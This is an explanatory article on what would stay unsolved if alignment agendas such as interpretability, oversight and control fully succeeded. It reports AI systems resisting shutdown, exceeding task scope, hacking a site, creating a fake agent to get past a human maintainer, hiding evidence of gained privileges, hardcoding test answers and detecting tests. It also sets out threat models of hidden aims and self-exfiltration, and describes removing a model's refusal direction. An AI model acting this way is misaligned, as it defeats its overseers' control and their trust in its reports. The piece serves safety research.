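# What would remain unsolved if each major alignment agenda fully succeeded

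## What does it mean to assume that an alignment agenda succeeds?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The concern dates back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) takes this warning as the field's starting point. Machine learning has made it harder to be sure, because developers no longer write out a system's behaviour. They choose a numerical objective, a learning algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well, and the developers then have to find out how the system behaves.

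Researchers pursue several agendas in response. An agenda is a research or policy programme with its own account of how it would make advanced AI safe. Most debate about agendas is about whether they will work. We can also assume that one fully succeeds, meaning that it achieves everything its proponents aim at and nothing more, and look for the danger that remains. This is the agenda's residual risk, and it may be large. Großmann divides the problem into three levels: defining what an AI should be aligned with, getting a system to comply, and living with the system in a society full of other systems and institutions. He argues that success at one level does not guarantee success at the next.

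### Five agendas in outline

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They hope this will give them a check that does not rely on the model's behaviour. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that a more capable model can behave more convincingly in a test, but it is less clear that it can get better at not thinking about the test. Some researchers hope for more than a check. John Wentworth, for example, has proposed redirecting a model's internal search towards a better goal once people can locate that search.

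Developers train models largely by judging their output, but those judgements become unreliable once the judge can no longer follow the work. Scalable oversight covers methods for judging AI work correctly when people could not do or check it unaided, for example by having weaker, trusted models critique a stronger model's answers. If the judge can tell sound work from work that is merely convincing, training rewards the sound work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes progress in limited settings but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

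Proponents of control assume that alignment may already have failed. They want to get useful work from a model that may be misaligned while preventing it from doing serious harm, so they limit what it can access and use other systems to monitor it. Hubinger describes control as a second layer of defence in case researchers do not solve the other problems in time. On this view, making sabotage difficult gives researchers longer to make effective use of a trustworthy AI system that does alignment research. Some developers already apply control techniques to working AI agents. But according to *Comprehension Audits*, nobody has yet demonstrated a complete argument that such techniques make a powerful, possibly misaligned system safe to deploy.

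Value learning targets an AI's goals themselves. Designers would have the AI infer what people value, for instance from their choices, and act on it, so the designers wouldn't have to write those values down in advance. An AI that inferred correctly would avoid harming people because it had learned what counts as harm to them. Großmann objects that behaviour is incomplete evidence of the intentions and values behind it.

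Governance is the set of laws, agreements and institutions that decide who may build and use AI, and how. At its most ambitious, it would keep dangerous systems from being built. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that building superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity) with present methods would probably end in human extinction, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this. Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) distinguishes two versions of such a response. One is a global pause on AI development, ideally lasting decades, with technology to verify compliance. The fallback, if the race continues, is for the more careful leading companies to agree to pause for as long as their lead over the others lasts and to spend that time on alignment research.

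### Outer, inner and intent alignment

The technical agendas address different parts of the alignment problem, and three terms distinguish them. A toy example from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), with one detail added, illustrates all three. Designers train a software agent in a series of mazes. They want it to find the way out, and they reward it whenever it reaches a door. In every training maze the doors happen to be red.

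Outer alignment means choosing a training target that is good to pursue. If designers want an agent to leave a maze but reward it for reaching any door, they have chosen the wrong target, because a maze may contain a cupboard. The cupboard door earns the reward but leads nowhere, so an agent that pursued the reward perfectly would sometimes end up in the cupboard instead of outside the maze.

Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue the chosen target. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and doors are the only red things in its training mazes. High training scores cannot distinguish an agent that learned to reach doors from one that learned to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the first agent walks to a door, while the second walks just as competently to a red chair. The second agent's behaviour is a failure of generalisation,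 because its skill carried over to a maze unlike those in training but the intended goal did not.

Deceptive alignment is a worse form of the same failure. Suppose the agent wants red things and also understands that its designers will alter it if it walks past a door. It will go to doors of any colour as long as it believes it is still being trained. Its record will look better than the record of the agent that was merely confused about redness, and more mazes of the same kind will not expose it.

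Hubinger's later definitions are looser. In 2025 he described inner alignment as making sure models behave well for the right reasons, so that the good behaviour extends to situations nobody can check, and outer alignment as overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. Oversight still matters for choosing a system's target, because people cannot set a good target for work they cannot evaluate.

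Intent alignment comes from Paul Christiano, whose *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. The maze agent would meet this definition if it were trying to do what its designers want, even if it took a wrong turn or mistakenly thought they wanted the cupboard. Christiano's example is an assistant who buys apples for someone without realizing that they prefer oranges. He adds that an aligned AI may overlook a harmful side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. His definition also places no condition on what the operator wants.

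### What would count as success

To assume that alignment succeeds, we need to define success as an achievement that someone could specify, at least in principle, before knowing the outcome. Großmann imagines an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system has done well by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, a definition based on eventual consequences would reclassify the system as misaligned. Under that definition, a successful agenda would have no residual risk, because any later harm would prove that it had not succeeded. Asking what success leaves unsolved would then be an empty question.

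Definitions of success can still vary greatly in how much they specify. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith (2025) defines a solution in terms of two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control. Carlsmith says an AI "goes rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, deceiving people about its motives, or escaping from the computers it runs on. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which rogue AIs end up with most of the power and people are sidelined or dead. This could happen without the AIs working together. Carlsmith compares them with humanity, which became the dominant species without any single group coordinating it.

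Benefits means only having access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. A society that could cure cancer with such a system but never does has achieved Benefits, and so has a totalitarian regime that misuses the system.

Carlsmith's definition of safety is similarly narrow. If people voluntarily hand power to AIs, without manipulation or coercion, they have not lost control in his sense, however badly things go afterwards. A dictator who orders an AI general to invade a neighbouring country has not lost control either, as long as the general keeps obeying him.

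Carlsmith distinguishes three ways of not failing. People *avoid* the alignment problem if they build no superintelligent agents. They *handle* it if they build such agents and keep Safety, but cannot safely use the agents' main abilities. They might, for example, be able to trust the agents only with mathematics, or only under extreme restrictions. They *solve* it if they build the agents, achieve both Safety and Benefits, and can safely get the performance the agents would give if they were trying their hardest. Avoiding or handling the problem may still bring the benefits, for instance through weaker AI or enhanced human thinking. If it does not, Carlsmith calls the outcome "costly non-failure" and thinks people should accept it if they must.

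This is a deliberately modest idea of a solution. In 2024 notes with nearly the same title, Carlsmith wrote that earlier writing on the subject had led him to picture AIs to which people would happily give almost arbitrary power, and he called this the wrong standard. In the 2025 essay, he lists five stricter standards but doesn't require any of them. One concerns the safety tax (Carlsmith writes "alignment tax"), which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance required to make a system safe.

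| Standard | What it would require | Why Carlsmith does not insist on it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | People can go on safely to the most powerful agents that could ever exist | The first superintelligences can do most of that work; if they find no safe way, unaided people would not have found one |
| Fully competitive safety | The same, at a pace that matches even extremely incautious developers, so that the safety tax is close to zero | The tax only has to be low enough given the rivals that really exist, and most of them have their own reasons to avoid losing control |
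| Near-term safety | No loss of control in roughly the first few decades after the first superintelligences | Aligning a system is one task and stabilising the world with it is another; some ways of stabilising it are frightening themselves |
| Permanent safety | No loss of control, ever | Seeking that much security means trying to control the future too tightly |
| Complete alignment | AIs that fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection | Limits on an AI's options, rules such as "don't lie", and the ability to correct it may be enough |

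Carlsmith's definition of solving the alignment problem omits near-term safety. As he points out, a developer could therefore meet it when a rogue AI is already loose, or when more reckless developers hold so much of the world's power that the solution comes too late to matter.

His definition works for single agendas only if Safety is removed from "solving". Safety is a fact about the whole world up to that moment, while an agenda delivers something narrower: explanations of models, correct judgements of their work, containment, learned values, or enforced rules. If the full success of interpretability included avoiding loss of control, interpretability would prevent loss of control by definition. The stricter standards still apply where an agenda's proponents aim for them. Those who want AI to learn what people would value on reflection are asking for complete alignment, so assuming their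 agenda fully succeeds means assuming complete alignment.

### Four steps and six test failures

For each agenda, we assume success as its proponents define it. We then list ways in which things could go badly and remove those that the success would prevent. Finally, we look for unstated conditions that the success depends on, such as a tool from another agenda or the cooperation of people who have no reason to cooperate.

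This exercise has a precedent of sorts in *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, a conversation published by the Future of Life Institute. Hubinger discussed eleven proposals and four common criteria for judging them: outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness, and performance competitiveness. Those criteria help to decide whether a proposal would work, whereas this report assumes that it does and uses a common list to find what it would leave unsolved. Nate Soares's critique of alignment plans and Andrew Critch's ranking of research areas are related exercises.

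For the second step, this reference uses a checklist of its own devising, the six test failures. Each is a story of two sentences.

1. *Hidden aims.* A model that runs a company's servers behaves impeccably in every test, because it has worked out that bad results would lead to retraining. Once it controls the backups as well, it copies itself elsewhere and stops taking instructions.
2. *Wrong target.* A health service trains a model to shorten its waiting lists, and the model pursues exactly that. It makes referrals so hard to get that sick people give up asking for them.
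3. *Harmful orders.* A general who is planning a coup tells a military AI to cut off the units loyal to the government. It does so quickly and well.
4. *A careless rival.* One laboratory spends an extra year making its system safe. A competitor skips the work, builds a more powerful system in the meantime and loses control of it.
5. *Gradual displacement.* Companies, courts and ministries hand one decision after another to AIs that do the work better and never disobey. Decades later people still vote, but their votes no longer change anything that matters.
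6. *Unnoticed errors.* An honest model designs the safety test for its successor and makes a mistake too subtle for any person or machine to spot. The successor passes, and its developers put it in charge of things it cannot safely run.

Only some of these stories end in a loss of control as Carlsmith defines it. Hidden aims and the careless rival lead directly to it. Harmful orders and gradual displacement need not, because somebody intended or accepted every step, so a checklist of only rogue AI risks would miss them. The stories also overlap, since the careless rival's system may well have hidden aims. The list leaves out harm done to AI systems themselves, which Carlsmith treats as a serious moral possibility.

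Intent alignment is a convenient test case because it is a property, not one of the five agendas. If every AI a careful laboratory builds tries to do what its operator wants, then none of those systems has hidden aims that conflict with its operator's wishes. This also solves the problem of the wrong target, at least in the story's version, because the model would treat the waiting-list figure as evidence of what the health service wants and recognize that it doesn't want sick people turned away. The other problems remain. The general can still carry out his coup, the rival is as careless as before, and people keep handing over decisions, perhaps faster because the systems are more helpful. The mistake in the safety test can also still happen, since a model can try to do what its operator wants and be wrong.

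The fourth step then reveals at least two assumptions: that the laboratory could tell it had succeeded, and that "what the operator wants" refers to something definite. Christiano himself thought this phrase was even more problematic than "trying".

An agenda that prevents one very likely catastrophe may be worth more than one that prevents three unlikely ones, so the number of failures an agenda leaves unsolved does not measure how much danger remains.

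### How near success is

All this was mainly theoretical until some researchers began to judge current methods nearly sufficient. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, published in early 2026, reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

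Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) that language models learn to understand good and bad from human text, and that fairly light training then pushes them towards the good. He cites an experiment by Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, in which a model playing a stock trader under pressure made an illegal insider trade. Instructions that strongly discouraged such behaviour reduced its rate to nearly zero, which suggests to him that the model had been guessing at what its managers wanted. He also cites Cundy and Gleave, who reduced a model's lying from 25% to 5% by training it against a lie detector that reads its internal states. He adds that developers get many attempts, and that each generation of well-behaved models can help supervise the next.

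In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, describes his team's tests, in which one AI tries to lure a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025. One category of misbehaviour, which the team calls agentic misalignment, fell to essentially zero after simple additions to the training. Leike says this is the most optimistic he has been, but that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce.

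Hubinger agrees, and is more specific about what remains untested. The misaligned models researchers have caught so far revealed their misalignment, often in their written reasoning. He worries most about training on long real-world projects, such as running a business for profit, because acquiring resources and influence helps a model succeed at them. In early 2024 he estimated a 20–25% chance that misalignment from such training would become a catastrophic problem. By late 2025 he thought developers had barely begun this kind of training, so he considered the good behaviour of existing models weak evidence about its effects.

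Christiano gave a much darker judgement in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening statement that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He said the odds are something like a coin flip if development continues as rapidly as possible. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and stressed that he spoke as a private citizen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

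Part of his argument is that training rewards models for high scores and not for helping anyone. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts the example he gave, in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software site to complete a challenge in an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent set up a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and vouch for the request. In a lecture covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said that models also increasingly recognise tests and adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for. This weakens the sort of measurement that encouraged Leike, although Leike's team had looked for the effect and judged it minor in the model they examined.

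The optimists and Christiano were working from different evidence. Garriga-Alonso published his essay in November 2025. In 2026 agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the evaluation organisation METR investigated. Großmann quotes one agent that noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". That is hard to reconcile with Garriga-Alonso's claim that models keep getting better at following their developers' intent. Other details fit his optimism better, because the agent wrote its reasoning where people could read it and was trying to finish a task, not to seize power. The incident shows that good behaviour had not become reliable, but it is weak evidence on whether models will develop hidden long-term aims.

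Much of the remaining disagreement is about how quickly AI will advance. In a reply to Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Garriga-Alonso expected AI to take 5 to 20 years to pass through the human range of intelligence, which leaves time for many rounds of trial and correction. Christiano sees perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a single year if nobody slows down. That timetable may leave few rounds of correction. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and he fears that a laboratory that slowed down would have its methods stolen.

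The disagreement also affects why it is useful to identify the leftover problems. Garriga-Alonso in effect assumes the technical agendas will succeed, so he sees the leftover problems as the work that remains. Those he wants people to take up next include a permanent dictator, economic forces that destroy what people value, and bioterrorism. Christiano thinks no current approach on its own has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find the answer themselves while they are rapidly improving. Anyone who accepts those odds will want to use several approaches at once, and will need to know which failures each one leaves for the others to address.

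## If we could fully understand a model's internals, what would remain?

Interpretability researchers disagree about what counts as success. Some want a reliable way to detect one danger, such as deception. Others want to explain anything a model does, and the most ambitious hope to read a model's goals and rewrite them. Achieving each of these would leave very different problems unsolved.

### Detecting, explaining and rewriting

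Suppose researchers could detect any property of a model that they can name. They could always tell whether a model was deceiving its users, and they could identify a model with hidden aims that behaves well in tests only to avoid retraining.

Locating a named property inside a model can also make tests useful again after models have learned to recognise them. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, but only because the model had become much better at noticing tests. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes how Anthropic's researchers corrected for this. They compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, on two contrasting prompts, one of which suggested a test. When they subtracted the difference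 from the activations during the real tests, misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of roughly 8%. The subtraction could have caused some of this behaviour by also disturbing concepts related to misalignment, though Nanda doubts that it did.

A detector only detects what someone thought to look for. The health service's model deceives no one in making referrals hard to get, so a deception detector would not flag it.

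A true explanation of a behaviour would be more useful, because it would distinguish dangerous aims from innocent mistakes. Nanda's team had to make this distinction when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown. While working through a series of maths problems, the model learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was simply confused, because it could not both finish the problems and comply. When the team instructed it to put shutdown above everything else, it always complied. In a follow-up, the research group Palisade found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so an explanation that is right for one model may be wrong for another.

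The team solved this case without looking inside the model. If we could fully explain a model's internals, we would get the same kind of answer even when its written reasoning is missing or dishonest. We could also find hidden aims, but only if someone asked why a model was behaving well, which people rarely do.

Rewriting is more powerful still. If developers could read and rewrite a model's goals, they could install their chosen target directly.

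### Just Retarget the Search

John Wentworth noticed that people who propose complicated alignment schemes often add that the schemes would work better with great interpretability tools. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he asked what such tools could achieve on their own and called his answer "Just Retarget the Search".

The proposal makes two assumptions. The first is that a model's internal concepts match human ones closely enough for people to find and use them. This would follow from the natural abstraction hypothesis (that different minds learning about the same world arrive at roughly the same concepts). The second is that the model has a general search process that can work towards many different goals. Wentworth's follow-up, *What’s General-Purpose Search*, compares this process to a route planner, which uses the same method for any start and end point and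 can split a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle into shorter trips and solve each the same way. In such a model, the goal is an input to the search, and somebody with good enough tools could change it.

The method has three steps:

1. Find the model's internal concept for whatever the designers want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process so that it aims at that concept.

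In the maze example, designers would find the agent's concept of the way out and make that the goal of whatever process plans its route, instead of guessing from training scores what goal it had learned. This is why Wentworth concludes that retargeting completely removes the problem of inner alignment. Outer alignment would remain a problem, because if the designers chose "door" as the target, the agent would still end up in the cupboard.

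He thought designers might have to build the target from several of the model's own concepts if no single one matched it, and that they would probably have to repeat the procedure during training, before a misaligned system could emerge. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in a model's internal language than "human values". He also thought the method too fragile for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal and because the target may lose its clear meaning when the system revises its concepts. For instance, if an AI learned much more about people, its old concept of what a user intends might turn out to cover several different things.

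In the comments on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, called the proposal an interesting baseline but doubted that the systems that matter would contain such a search. He thought the proposal relied on a very specific claim about how intelligence works, a subject people know little about. Search also takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but then most of the work is coming up with those plans, and changing how the model chooses among them may not help.

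Shah also preferred schemes that benefit from weaker interpretability tools. In debate, a form of scalable oversight, two AIs argue in front of a judge. Even if the debaters can only prove that particular neurons are active, one can point out that the other is thinking about how to make pathogens. Retargeting cannot use such partial knowledge.

Wentworth agreed that the disagreement depended on these points. He replied that a search process need not try everything, because it can generate its own shortcuts by ignoring some of the constraints. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps identify paths worth trying. This shortcut works for any two points in the maze, so it would still work if the goal changed.

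Shah then asked which design Wentworth had in mind. If the whole AI is one search with a single built-in goal, training is likely to fill it with shortcuts that serve only that goal. If search is a subroutine, another part of the AI selects the problems it works on, and that part is what needs to be aligned. Wentworth meant roughly the subroutine, but he wanted to change only its outermost call, the overall problem from which all the smaller problems follow. Shah found this structure plausible and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to depend more on skills tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

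Shah also doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human, even with the ability to read and edit the brain, while Wentworth thought it would basically work. Wentworth mentioned a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas, which suggests that people can take on almost any goal and work out how to reach it. But he expected a retargeted person to be quite unlike a normal one, because people mostly act out of habit.

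Another commenter, Mark Xu, thought that even if retargeting worked, it could leave an AI much weaker than an unmodified one. The chess program Stockfish, for example, combines a search with specialised knowledge about winning. If someone told it to keep as many pawns as possible instead, the search would still run, but its tables of solved endgames would be useless. One reply was that this weakness would not matter if people retargeted every relevant AI, since all of them would then pursue good goals, if inefficiently. That would require every developer to cooperate, which interpretability cannot ensure.

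The exchange does not settle what future systems will look like. If Shah is right, no single part of a model would contain its goal, so better tools alone would not let anyone rewrite that goal.

### What the tools would leave to people

Even if we had these tools and models that suited them, somebody would still have to choose the model's goal. A health service might choose "shorten the waiting lists", which a model could achieve by obstructing referrals. Good tools would help here more than Wentworth's conclusion suggests, because staff could read the model's plan, see the obstruction, and change the goal before anyone came to harm. But they could only catch consequences that appear in the plan and that they recognise as bad. If a goal causes harm over decades, the model may never have predicted that harm, and the plan would not show it.

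Finding the cause of a model's behavior doesn't fix it, though sometimes the cause is easy to remove. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or Arabic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this with a tool that translates activations into English. The translations suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as a foreign one. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

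Developers can correct faulty data, but they would find it harder to deal with an aim that arises from the training that makes a model useful. Hubinger fears this will happen with long real-world projects. Training the model until the detector no longer flags the aim can teach the model to evade the detector. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested using the tools to decide when to restart training instead. Developers would adjust the training, check the model's goal as soon as one emerged, and start again if it was wrong. This might take many attempts, and developers could not use the tools to work out what to adjust.

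In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) could not point to a safety success from interpretability, although he is enthusiastic about the field. He gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and the company fixed it with further training and new standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced it to anything inside the model.

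Full understanding would also produce far more explanations than people could read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the translation tool produces hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation it reads. A model computes new activations for every token it processes, so fully translating a 1,000-token answer would take hundreds of thousands of tokens for just one layer. Other AIs would have to do most of the reading. People would then need to know that those AIs reported their findings honestly and missed nothing important, which is a problem for scalable oversight.

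A true finding also doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda imagined a model that puts a major security flaw into important monitoring code. The cause might be sabotage or confusion, and he expects no proper response unless researchers can make a rigorous case for what happened, why, and whether anyone should care. Perfect tools would let them make that case to anyone who trusted the tools. But a company that would lose its lead by withdrawing the model has a motive to distrust them, and outsiders without access to the model could not check the finding.

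The same understanding also helps people build stronger systems, and some researchers count this in its favour. Induction heads are components that help a language model continue patterns from earlier in a text. Potts credits their discovery with better designs for a competing type of model, and he wants the field to produce more improvements like this. The company Goodfire is developing ways to steer training with interpretability, which it calls intentional design. If these methods work, a laboratory that cares little about safety can use them too.

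Understanding can also help people remove safeguards. Nanda's team found that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so anyone who can edit the activations can switch refusal off. Full success would give the general planning a coup a better version of this method, which his engineers could use to find and remove whatever made his military AI hesitate.

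### How far off is full understanding?

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. His reason was close to Hubinger's, that an AI can fake its behaviour more easily than its thoughts. In 2025 he rejected this argument because it applies a stricter standard to behavioural tests than to interpretability. Models store more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap, and even the best tools make errors in separating them. Researchers also struggle to prove that something is absent. If they find no sign of deception, they may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough to rule it out.

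Nanda suggested roughly defining high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He expected neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to be that reliable against a superintelligence, but recommended using both because they are likely to fail in different ways. His forecast excluded breakthroughs by large numbers of AI researchers, whose effects he felt unable to predict.

In December 2025 his team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives disappointing progress as one reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features that people can interpret. It judged them by how accurately the features reproduced the activations, which in hindsight showed little about whether the method was useful. The features helped reveal things nobody had thought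 to look for, but when researchers already knew which concept they wanted, simpler methods usually did better. Anthropic's fix for Sonnet 4.5, for example, needed only one pair of prompts.

Models had also begun to show awareness of being tested and hints of scheming, which researchers could study directly. Most existing techniques struggled with long written reasoning and with models that work as agents. The team now chooses tasks that resemble a future safety problem, such as extracting a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, and tries the simplest methods first. It answers "Maybe?" to the objection that this is just giving up, and acknowledges that it has abandoned complete reverse-engineering but still aims to make advanced AI go well. Anthropic describes a milder shift in its own work, from mapping internal mechanisms towards applying its methods to real models.

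Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues for keeping the original goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal wrong assumptions all at once. He also thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail, which matters if future AI looks very different from today's.

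Gao's evidence of progress is that explanations have become much smaller. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team uses small models trained from scratch to be easy to interpret. He thinks a fully interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018, is possible, but every existing technique scores zero by the strictest measures of understanding.

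A sceptical reader replied that full human understanding is probably unattainable because AIs absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. Even answering a single question correctly requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. This reader still wanted the ambitious work to continue because it might produce new tools.

This dispute affects what we can assume full success would provide. If success means achieving what proponents aim for, Google DeepMind's programme would produce a collection of methods that work on particular problems. It would not provide the ability to read and rewrite any model's goals. Only something like Gao's programme aims for that, and it is the furthest from succeeding.

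### What audits found in 2026

Alignment audits are the best measure of how useful the tools are now. Researchers train a model to have a secret, and an auditor tries to find it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained not to confess it. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the models. The best result, 58.0%, came from a tool that works without access to a model's internals. With this tool, a helper model writes many varied openings, and the audited model continues them as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant.

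Tools that use the internals did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained harder against confessing. This was partly because the agent made poor use of good evidence. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers the tests expected. The internal tool picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. This is a small example of the shortage of good readers, although more capable agents may do better.

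These results may overstate how well behavioural tools would work against a model with hidden aims. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditors without access to the internals did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned their hidden bias (a correlation of 0.79). A model trying to conceal an aim has good reason not to write it down.

The natural language autoencoder is the most promising attempt to read what a model doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to understand. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which pushes the first copy to include as much information about the activation in the text as possible.

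The researchers tested the new tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into recipes. All the habits had one cause. The model had learned from invented documents that the system that scores models during training has certain biases, and it behaved in ways it expected those biases to reward. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find this cause. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. The new tool made success at least four times as likely, but the auditor still failed in about six out of seven audits.

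The tool also detected suspicions that Claude had not expressed. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the time the translations showed signs that it suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users. These percentages are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how strongly the model believed it was in one. In one blackmail test, the tool found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, probably because the researchers had translated only fifty tokens of a very long response.

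By late 2026 such translations were common in pre-release audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that devised a way to gain extra computer privileges and then removed the evidence. The translations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, they showed the model apparently reasoning about a grader, though neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading.

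The translations can be wrong. Some contain details that appear nowhere in the original text, and a false claim about the model's thinking is harder to check than one about the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that accurate reconstruction shows only that an explanation contains enough information to regenerate the activation, not that each claim in it is true. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

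Cost is another obstacle. Each translator is trained to read one model, and training a new one for every modified copy would cost more than the audit. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested existing translators on twelve modified models, each of which had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. This is encouraging for an auditor who knows what a secret would look like, but one who doesn't would have to pick it out from everything else the translator produced.

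Fraser-Taliente and colleagues managed a very small version of rewriting. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". The researchers edited the translation of its plan to refer to a mouse, converted the edited text back into an activation, and used this to alter the model's internal state. The rhyme changed about half the time. They redirected a plan for one line of verse, whereas Wentworth's method would have to replace the goal behind everything a model does.

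### The six test failures

The verdicts below assume the strongest kind of success, in which careful developers can read and rewrite a model's goals and actually do so.

| Test failure | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden aims | Removed | Developers could find the server model's real goal and replace it before giving the model control of anything. A detector alone would only reduce the danger, because they would still need a repair. |
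| Wrong target | Reduced | The health service could see that the model planned to obstruct referrals, but would still have to choose a better target. |
| Harmful orders | Untouched | The military AI is doing what the general wants, and he could use the same tools to remove any reluctance. |
| A careless rival | Untouched | The rival skips the safety work, and published discoveries about how models work might even speed it up. |
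| Gradual displacement | Untouched | The AIs have no bad aims to find. Institutions may hand over decisions sooner to systems that they can inspect. |
| Unnoticed errors | Reduced | The model that designed the faulty test honestly believes in it, so its goals reveal nothing. Developers could examine the successor directly, but might miss the same flaw there. |

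## If people could correctly judge work beyond their own ability, what would remain?

Even with full interpretability, people would have to judge how well other AIs had read the explanations, and the same difficulty arises with any work people can't check. If a reviewer approves large programs because they look right, a model trained on those approvals learns to write programs that look right. Proponents of scalable oversight want to give reviewers enough help to recognize and reward correct programs.

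### Amplification, weak-to-strong generalisation and debate

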